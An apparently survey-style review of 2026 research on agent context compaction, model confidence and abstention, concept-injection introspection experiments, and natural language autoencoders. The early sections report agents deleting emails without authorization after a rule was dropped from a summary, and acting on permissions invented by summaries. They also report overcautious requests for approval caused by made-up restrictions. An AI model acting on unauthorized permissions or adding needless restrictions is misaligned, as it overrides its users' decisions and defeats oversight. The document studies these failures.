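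Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether losing such a rule changes what an agent does in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, they sent a scripted message asking it to continue, which did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The rule was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions, but in only 2 of the other 25. When the team restated the rule after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. So the missing rule caused many of the deletions, though restating it was not always enough.

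Their larger test, CONPACT, showed much heavier losses than Salle and colleagues found. On average, the compaction methods preserved only 17% of the rules that the team inserted into long conversations. Most of the summarizers were small or medium-sized open models, and the team usually placed the rule once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated material. In 126 cases where the rule came from a real software issue, no method preserved more than 28.6% of the rules.

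Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a small model reads each user message, copies any lasting rules into a separate list, and adds the list to every summary. Keeping a rule therefore doesn't depend on the summarizer including it. This method preserved more than 90% of the rules, and the model given the summaries then followed the rules in 93% to 96% of test questions.

### Permissions that nobody gave

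A summary can also add something that was never in the history. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied this in office and coding tasks where a record showed exactly what the agent was allowed to do. In new tasks, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries contained an invented restriction and 0.1% contained an invented permission. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 2.4% and 1.3%. In one case, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

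Chu then restarted the agent from the moment of compaction and replaced only the false sentences, using filler of similar length. For 30 summaries with false permissions, each run four times, the results were:

| What the agent continued from | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| The original summary | 24 of 120 |
| The summary with the false permission replaced | 7 of 120 |
| The summary with other sentences replaced | 25 of 120 |
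| The full history | 0 of 120 |

The false sentence evidently caused most of these actions. But Chu pooled these two sets of runs only after seeing the results, and a later, smaller set showed a weaker effect (a drop from 17 of 48 runs to 11). In the main comparison, all the summaries where the replacement helped came from gpt-oss-20b, in only four kinds of task. The agent also never saw the user's request again after compaction, which may have given the summary more influence than it would have in a commercial product.

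*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports a much stronger effect for memories stored as structured records. When a record wrongly showed that the agent had permission, the agent acted without authorization in 99.0% of trials. When only the record was corrected, it did so in 1 of 390 trials.

The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In Chu's early tests, the agent asked for unnecessary confirmation in 251 of 256 runs, and replacing the restrictions reduced this to 151. In the main test, which Chu had specified in advance, the number hardly changed (126 to 119 of 148). Most of these restrictions came after the agent had asked to act on the wrong target and the system had refused. Deleting the restriction did not show the agent which target was allowed. When Chu replaced the restriction with the true permission, including the right target, the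 number fell to 43.

Many invented restrictions also began before the summary. In 46 of 64 early cases, the agent had guessed in its reasoning that the action might need approval, and the summary turned the guess into a requirement. The agent's instructions may have encouraged such guesses, because they included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. In new tasks, this cut the share of summaries with an invented restriction from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agent still asked for the approvals it needed about as often as before.

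## Confidence as an internal summary that governs whether a model answers

A coding agent's summary can run to thousands of tokens, but a model's confidence fits in a single number, an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A model with such an estimate could use it to decide whether to answer a question or abstain, which would be control based on monitoring. Researchers use the word "confidence" for several things, however:

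- Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to its answer when it generates it.
- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "Likely" or "80%".
- Internal confidence is a pattern in the model's activations that predicts one or both of these.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presented Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with its own answers to trivia questions and asked it to rate its confidence. Six measures based on answer probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers replaced these activations with those from a question where Gemma's confidence had been low, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Gemma had evidently assessed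 its answer and stored the result before it processed the request for a rating, much as Li's models stored decisions at line breaks.

### Four phases of an abstention experiment

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their confidence. The test used 1,000 four-option factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen had to answer with a single number, without reasoning first. The main results are for GPT-4o.

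In phase 1, the model had to pick one of the four options, and GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. The team recorded the probability of the chosen option. Because such probabilities are often too high, they rescaled them using a separate set of questions:

confidence = softmax(z / τ)

Here z is the model's raw scores for the options, and softmax turns these into probabilities. A larger τ makes the probabilities more even, and τ = 4.1 made them best match GPT-4o's actual accuracy. In a separate run, the model saw its answer and rated it on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Since the model could not yet abstain, neither measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

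Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which the model was told to choose if it saw no clearly correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. The table shows how well different measures predicted whether it would abstain, in pseudo-R², where 0 means the measure didn't help and values near 1 mean almost perfect prediction.

| Predictor | Pseudo-R² |
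|---|---|
| Rescaled answer probability from phase 1 | 0.106 |
| Difficulty (how often GPT-4o was right in 20 other runs) | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording of the question | 0.017 |
| How closely Wikipedia text matched the question | 0.005 |

Confidence was by far the best predictor, but at 0.106 it still left most of the variation unexplained. Stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than answer probability did.

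#### Steering Gemma towards or away from abstaining

Phase 3 was the causal test, and it required access to activations, so the team used Gemma. They built the steering direction as follows:

1. For questions that Gemma had answered correctly in phase 2, they calculated a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining.
2. They selected 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, with a similar mix of chosen options in each group.
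3. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma answers, and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one.

They then added or subtracted this direction at the same position on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering, and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering. The 59.5-point difference between the two steered rates combines the effects of opposite interventions.

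Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. The additional answers Gemma gave under high-confidence steering were therefore right about 51% of the time, not much less often than the answers it gave when steered towards abstaining.

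The team also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how often Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. They conclude that steering mainly changed confidence and left the decision rule largely intact.

This analysis can't show whether an estimate of being right produced the shift, because the supposed intermediate variable is almost a restatement of the outcome. The team calculated the shift from the probabilities that the steered model gave the five options, and Gemma always output the most probable one. It therefore abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer, and the shift is the change in the gap between those two probabilities.

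In phase 4, the team told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold and its phase 1 confidence together predicted abstention better (pseudo-R² of 0.241) than the threshold alone (0.105). GPT-4o was also overcautious, since at 80% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. These results suggest that a model can apply a changing threshold to something related to its confidence, but in this phase the team changed only the threshold, not the model's confidence.

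### An estimate, or the appeal of answering

Steering might make Gemma abstain less often by raising its confidence in its answers, or it might act directly on the choice to abstain. The team built the steering direction from the contrast between answering and abstaining, at the position where the model makes that choice. The direction might therefore make options 1 to 4 more probable and option 5 less probable without changing any estimate of whether the answer is right.

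A result from Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues adds to this doubt. Steering Gemma at the last token before its answer did not change its stated confidence, while steering at the line break after the answer did. Their task used open questions instead of answer options, but Gemma's stated confidence does not seem to depend on the position where the other team steered abstention.

Reversing the rule would be a good way to test whether steering changes Gemma's confidence estimate or directly changes how appealing the options are. If Gemma had to choose option 5 when its confidence was high and otherwise give its best answer, steering that raises the estimate should make option 5 more common, while steering that makes options 1 to 4 more appealing should make it less common. Extreme thresholds under the original rule would also help. If Gemma had to answer whenever its confidence was above 0%, lowering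 the estimate should make little difference, but steering directly towards option 5 should still increase abstention. A direction that represents a confidence estimate should also affect other behaviour, such as stated confidence and how often the model checks its work.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) instead built the direction before the model, Gemma 4 31B, was told it could abstain, by contrasting activations just after answers with high and low stated confidence. Kumaran removed the part of the direction shared with answer probability and applied the rest when the model later chose whether to abstain. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence reduced it by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. A preference for particular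 option numbers is much less likely to explain these effects.

Kumaran does not think that the direction represents an estimate of correctness, however, but a readiness to commit to the answer. The argument rests on comparing how well stated confidence predicts two things (a score of 0.5 is again chance):

gap = score for predicting abstention − score for predicting correctness

Across eight models, four of them trained to reason, the gap averaged +0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for answer probability. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later abstain, but only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct.

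A mistaken estimate would leave a similar gap. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer will stand by it, so her confidence predicts her decision better than it predicts whether she is right. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence. The reversed rule could help here too, since a model that uses an estimate, even a bad one, should be able to apply it in either direction.

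In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) decoded activations into text to measure how strongly a model represented each of two competing answers, such as Paris and New York for the capital of France. Directly amplifying one answer made the model give it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. This effect does not require an estimate of how good either answer is. They also found that models followed instructions for resolving a conflict more closely when the two answers were more evenly matched internally, which they regard as supporting evidence of monitoring.

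### Decisions instead of self-reports

Researchers can't ask animals how sure they are, so they let the animals opt out of difficult trials. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method to language models. In its Delegate Game, a model receives a teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. It then tries to maximize the team's score by either answering each new question or passing it to the teammate. A model that can predict its own accuracy should keep the questions it is likely to get right.

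The model might instead judge difficulty from the question itself, as a person could guess that an obscure date is hard to recall. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length and similar cues, and where possible for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly in an earlier test was at most 0.3 across 17 models. The correlation between keeping a question and the model's certainty in the earlier test, measured by entropy, reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally did better.

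Ackerman also tested whether possible answers were just competing with the option to delegate, a concern similar to the one about steering. In another version, the model first said only whether it would answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was weaker but generally remained in the models tested. This evidence is correlational, but it is some of the best that the appeal of particular answer tokens doesn't fully explain the effect.

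The models made poor use of what they knew. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet formed a team that was more accurate than either member alone, and only on two of the four question sets. Still, when Ackerman asked models for their confidence directly, the ratings depended more on surface cues, and usually less on the models' own uncertainty, than the decisions in the game did.

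Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is told that its previous answer, which it can't see, was wrong, and has to give a different one. Many models changed their answers more often than when told the answer had been lost in transmission. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, none of random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise explained the increase on either set of multiple-choice questions. But even the best models made only about half the changes they should have.

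Confidence might also govern whether a model rejects an answer it has already given. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 its answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then let it answer again. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, compared with 27% of those it endorsed. Answer probability did not help predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (0.48), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.74).

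The team then corrupted the model's representation of the answer, which made the model worse at detecting errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break after the answer recovered some of this ability. The position that affects stated confidence therefore also affects error detection, as expected if it holds an internal estimate. Activations there also predicted which changed answers would be right, though only weakly (0.61). Stated confidence and answer probability could not predict this.

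### Whether the stated number has any effect

The causal evidence so far concerns internal signals, not the confidence a model states. In the four-phase experiment, the model's earlier rating predicted whether it would abstain but could not have caused that decision, because the model never saw the rating when deciding. The two clearly have a common cause, and Kumaran likewise concludes that both reflect a shared internal state.

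The same problem arises within longer reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cut reasoning traces short and asked models how confident they were in their partial solutions. The models rated the same partial solutions lower when the problem appeared without additional context, which matched the changes in how often they checked their work. But the paper collected these ratings separately, so the ratings can't explain the checking.

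Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, came closer to testing whether models use their stated confidence. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. If c is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. At 85% confidence, answering loses an average of 0.65 points. Yet abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the team told the models to use their confidence to decide. GPT-4o did respond to thresholds in the four-phase experiment, perhaps partly because the instructions gave the threshold, so it didn't have to work one out from a penalty.

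The team then had a program apply the formula to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved every model's score at high penalties. GPT-5-nano, for example, went from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All the scores were still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better, but the ratings contained useful information that the models had not used. Software can therefore use a model's stated confidence to control whether its answer is given.

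An experimenter could test whether a written confidence rating directly affects the model by adding "Confidence: 20%" or "Confidence: 95%" after the same answer and checking whether the model abstains. Also steering the internal confidence signal would show whether the decision follows that signal or the written number when the two disagree. The model might treat the number as a hint from the user, so the experiment should also include a version that attributes the rating to someone else.

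## Models reporting on thoughts planted in their activations

Researchers can compare a model's confidence ratings with how often it is right, but they have no such check for a statement like "I'm thinking about bread." Models have learned from human writing about thoughts, so they can produce such statements whatever their activations contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) created a check by planting a known concept in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and then asking the models about it. If the answer depends on the planted concept, it is an introspective report, meaning a statement about an internal state that depends causally on that state and not only on the visible text.

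### How concept injection works

1. Build a direction. The researcher records the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average activations for the same request with other words. What remains roughly represents the concept of bread.
2. Explain the test. The researcher tells the model that some trials will include an injected thought, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
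3. Inject the concept. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, the software changes the activations at one layer: new activation = old activation + α × direction. The number α sets the strength.
4. Score the reply. It counts as a success only if the model reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept, so a model that has already written "bread" three times could work out from its own text that something is wrong.

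Claude Opus 4.1, the best model Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make a model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Injecting random directions worked in only 9 of 100 trials, even at about four times the strength.

The 20% figure is for the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and a well-chosen injection strength. The prompt matters too. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested it had detected the injection.

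### Four criteria

Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a report introspective.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the state is true | The model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | "I'm a language model", which it learned in training |
| Internality | The state does not affect the report through the model's own earlier output | The model infers an obsession with bread from its last few sentences |
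| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before reporting it | An urge to say "love" completes the sentence "I'm thinking about…" |

Injection tests grounding directly, because the researcher changes the model's internal state without changing the text. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. An urge to say "bread" can make the model say "bread", but some further step is needed for that urge to make it answer "yes" to a question about injections.

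### Whether the model meant to say it

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model read a sentence and was asked for the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the concept of bread injected before the reply. Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

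Injecting the concept after the filled-in reply had no similar effect. The model evidently judged whether the word was its own by using activations stored before the word appeared, not only by working out again from the text what it would have said. This experiment worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, and the first worked best at a different layer, so the two kinds of report probably rely on different mechanisms.

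### From an injection to a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the path from injection to report in Gemma 3 27B. Across 500 concepts, the model detected about 39% of injections and gave no false alarms. Before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Post-training therefore removed the false alarms but hardly changed how often the model reported real injections.

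The team used OLMo, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, to find out when the ability to detect injected thoughts appears. After OLMo had learned to imitate example answers, it still reported an injected thought more often without an injection than with one. It could tell the two apart only after the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

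To study the mechanism, the team broke the computation in Gemma's layers into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Just after the injection, a very large number of features, which the team calls evidence carriers, respond weakly, each to its own kind of disturbance. In later layers, other features, called gates, are active by default and push the answer towards "No". The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to say "Yes".

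When the team held the leading gates at their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed levels into runs without an injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of trials. Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. When the team started the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought, the model named the right concept in 57.7% of trials, and holding the gates at their normal level reduced this to 46.2%.

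A model that answers "No" when asked about an injected thought may still have information about it. Removing a direction linked to refusals raised detection at a lower injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts.

#### Separating "whether" from "where"

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the affected word's label, or "none" if nothing had been injected. Only the first token of its answer counted, so the model had no earlier output to draw on, and the team didn't need another model to judge the reply.

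| Model | Right label after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words and are somewhat inflated, because the team kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama's results also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

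The team found two groups of attention heads. A set of 32 gate heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports an injection, and one or two router heads in a later layer affect which word it reports. If the team takes the gate heads' outputs from a run with the injection at word 3 and the router heads' outputs from a run with it at word 7, the model usually reports word 7. If the gate heads' outputs come from a run with no injection, the model tends to answer "none", even though the router heads' outputs still carry a location.

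A model can thus contain the information it would need for a report without reporting it. But this circuit detects an artificial disturbance, and neither team shows that the same parts are active when a model describes its ordinary reasoning.

### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but it correctly named the injected concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should resemble the injected concept, as when someone guesses "cake" for "bread".

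Lederman and Mahowald also found that stopping the injection before the model began its reply hardly changed detection, but when the injection was in the middle and later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later than wrong ones. At one layer, they came after an average of about 43 words, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is, and that continuing the injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word. They compare this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often make up plausible causes for their own behaviour.

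The controls also show that Qwen tends to say yes. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It said yes to the injection question more often than that, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

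Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sensitivity to the content of injected concepts. They injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation. Their model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, denied the injection in its replies, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting it, and the model could identify the concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that lingering effects of steering could make the right concept more probable without the model having recognized it. Both sides agree that models can detect something, but disagree about whether they detect any of the content.

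### The demand for privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that detection alone doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense. They require two things:

- Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not provide.
- Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my normal state has changed".

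Concept injection meets the first condition by design. To test how specific the detection is, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting some injections with very few false alarms, but they also labelled many of the new trials as injections. When the team offered "manipulated by the prompt" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Their reports seem to reflect a general signal that something is unusual.

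Even a model that passed this test might fail the second condition. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule could be very accurate without involving any introspection.

Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They count detecting an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through earlier output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could genuinely monitor its states without knowing where they came from. A person, for example, can notice that she is anxious without knowing whether coffee or an exam caused it. So the confusion between prompts and injections is evidence against a specific detector of injections, but not against every kind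 of monitoring.

Some evidence of privileged access also comes from outside injection experiments. *Me, Myself, and π* reports that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than other models predict it. However, a model might do this by working out what it would answer and describing the result, which doesn't require it to represent its own states.

The latest work suggests that the task may be easier than it looks. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a strong disturbance into one of nine sentences and asked a version of OLMo which one it was. Early in training, a simple probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of its base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the team injected the disturbance at layer 6 instead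 of layer 0. Even when the model had random weights, the probe scored 37.2%. An injection leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that learns to report it hasn't necessarily learned to inspect anything subtler.

Part of this dispute is about what the word "introspection" means. Self-reports that only indicate that something is unusual have some value for understanding a model, but they can't be used to explain why the model chose one plan over another.

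### Correct reports that bypass the state

Most self-reports come from ordinary conversations, where nobody has injected anything. In those cases, a report can be right without depending on the state it describes:

```
visible text ───► internal state ───► report ───► later reasoning
      │                                 ▲
      └─────────────────────────────────┘
```

The lower arrow is a bypass, where the model's report about its state doesn't depend on that state. For example, if a user insults a model and the model then says it is in a negative state, it may have inferred this from the insult, as any reader could. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. They argue that it matters for safety because what a model learned about itself in training, such as "I am risk-seeking", may be wrong in unfamiliar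 situations, whereas a report that depends on the model's current state would change with that state.

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) gives a short proof that observation can't settle the matter. What an observer can measure is

P(R | C, D, I)

Suppose that a model uses its internal state to answer a prompt, and answers "calm" 70% of the time. Another mechanism could ignore the state and answer "calm" at random with the same probability. If it matched the model's probabilities for every prompt, it would produce exactly the same distribution of reports. The reports would differ only if someone changed the model's internal state without changing the prompt.

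The difficulty remains even with access to the activations. In an ordinary run, the text so far determines the activations, so anything a model could compute from them could in principle also be computed from the text.

The bypass is also a practical problem. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how strongly they represented each competing answer internally. Singh and colleagues then trained a probe that received only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing about the conflict between the answers. For the correct answer, the probe predicted the strength category correctly 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B, compared with 46% for the model itself, and 57% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 48%. The models may therefore have relied on something as simple as how common each name is.

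*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* also describes an experiment in which three models predicted what they would say if someone steered them towards an emotion such as joy. The prompt included example answers from a different emotion, and the models' predictions shifted towards that emotion. The shift was small, at most about 14% of the distance between the two emotions' answers. Because the models were not being steered when they made these predictions, the experiment shows how suggestible the predictions are but provides little evidence about reports on a current state.

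#### What interventions can and cannot rule out

A model can't use the visible text to tell whether a concept was injected, because the text is the same with and without the injection. However, the injected direction could affect the model's report without passing through the state that the report describes. According to Macar, Yang and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider asking the model whether it detects an injection the strongest test so far, because an injected concept such as bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

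Even a grounded report may be imprecise. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering models along emotional directions changed their numerical ratings of their own states as expected, but a rating was often more closely associated with a different state than with the one the model was asked to rate. It also found no strong evidence that the ratings tracked the model's state before the question.

Training with interventions may make models less likely to bypass an internal signal when they report on it. In ordinary data, the signal and the cues to it in the text occur together, so a model can report correctly from either. If researchers change the signal and leave the text alone, only a report based on the signal stays correct. Rubin and colleagues cite Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that accurate reports can rely on correlated information instead of the signal, and that training on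 interventions reduces this reliance.

Macar, Yang and colleagues also trained only a constant vector, added to Gemma's activations, on examples with and without an injection. Detection of new concepts rose by 74.7 percentage points, still without false alarms. They cite Rivera and Africa (2026), who reached 95.5% detection by training a model more extensively. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may install a mechanism for one task and reveal nothing about a general ability.

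Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs of grounding inside the network. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Hidden random weights determined each character's preferences, and the model was never trained to describe them. Early in training, the model's choices fit the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later, the first correlation was 0.92 and the second was 0.83.

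The team then compared the parts of the trained additions to the network that mattered for choosing with the parts that mattered for describing. Their similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. So accurate reports seem to draw on some of the same stored preferences as the choices. This kind of test could help when nobody can check what a report says, though so far it has worked only in this narrow setting.

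### Whether the report changes anything afterwards

Atkinson and colleagues collected choices and descriptions in separate conversations, so neither could affect the other. The choices and descriptions agreed because they had a common cause, a single set of stored preferences. A report can therefore be perfectly grounded and still not affect what the model does next.

All the experiments above examine how a model's internal state affects its report. Concept injection doesn't test how the report affects later reasoning, because the researcher changes the state, records the report and ends the trial. Experiments that steer a model's confidence likewise change the internal signal rather than a written rating.

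In August 2026, an argument circulated that nobody had studied whether a model's report on its internal state changes that state, as putting a feeling into words can change the brain's response to it. Part of the argument was that concept injection is correlational, which goes too far because the method does intervene on the model's state. But concept injection doesn't test the effect of the report itself, so the criticism is correct on that point.

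It proposes a weaker remedy, which is to record when a model reports a problem, such as drifting into a long-winded style, and compare the output that follows with output from similar periods without a report. This comparison can't rule out a common cause of the report and the later output. To rule that out, an experimenter has to change the report while keeping the model's state the same.

A few existing results come close to answering the question. Macar, Yang and colleagues wrote the start of the model's report themselves, "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and the model often went on to name the right concept. But naming the concept only completes the report, and the concept was still being injected. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and the concept was stronger in their activations than when they were told not to think about aquariums.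 Written words can therefore change a model's internal state without changing its task, though these words came from the user and not from the model's own report.

Other evidence suggests that detection may have little effect on behaviour. Zou and colleagues note that in Rivera and Africa's work, a model could learn to detect steering without becoming better at resisting it.

Training on reflections can also change a model's behaviour on tasks where it writes none. In Counterfactual Reflection Training, developers interrupt a model partway through a task, ask what matters in the situation, and train it only on its answer. The model later behaves differently even when nobody interrupts it, so the effect must come from changes to its weights rather than from a reflection it has just written.

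Singh and colleagues argue that a signal looks more like self-monitoring if other processes use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer or control what happens next. This could happen entirely within the activations, without a written report.

An experimenter could directly test whether a model's report affects what it writes next by injecting the concept of bread while the model writes the report, then stopping the injection and asking the model to summarize a news story. In half of the trials, the experimenter would change "I detect an injected thought about bread" to "I don't detect anything", or the reverse. If the report has an effect, the model should keep bread out of its summary more often when the report mentions the injected thought.

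As in the tests of summaries, some runs should reprocess the conversation without the keys and values stored during the injection, so that only the words can have an effect. The other runs would keep the planted state, so the experimenter could see whether a true report helps the model correct for it.

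## Editing a written description of a model's internal state

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to change a model's activations by editing English text. One model describes an activation in words, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Researchers can then try to plant a concept such as bread by editing the description, instead of first building a direction for it from contrasting prompts. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether writing the activation from an edited description back into Claude Opus 4.6 changes what the model does next.

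### From an activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text. It consists of two models, which both start as copies of the target model, the one under study:

- The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation from one layer and one position takes the place of a word. It writes four or five short passages about that activation.
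- The reconstructor reads this description and outputs an estimate of the activation. It has only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from.

If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The team first scales every activation to the same length, so only its direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

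FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with example summaries written by another model. The team cut ordinary texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text so far. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The team told Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, so the summaries read like reports on a model's thoughts, although Opus 4.5 saw only the text. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

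In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation h. Each description z receives the reward −‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructor's prediction of h, so descriptions that allow a better reconstruction become more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned at the start. This stage raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.6 and 0.8.

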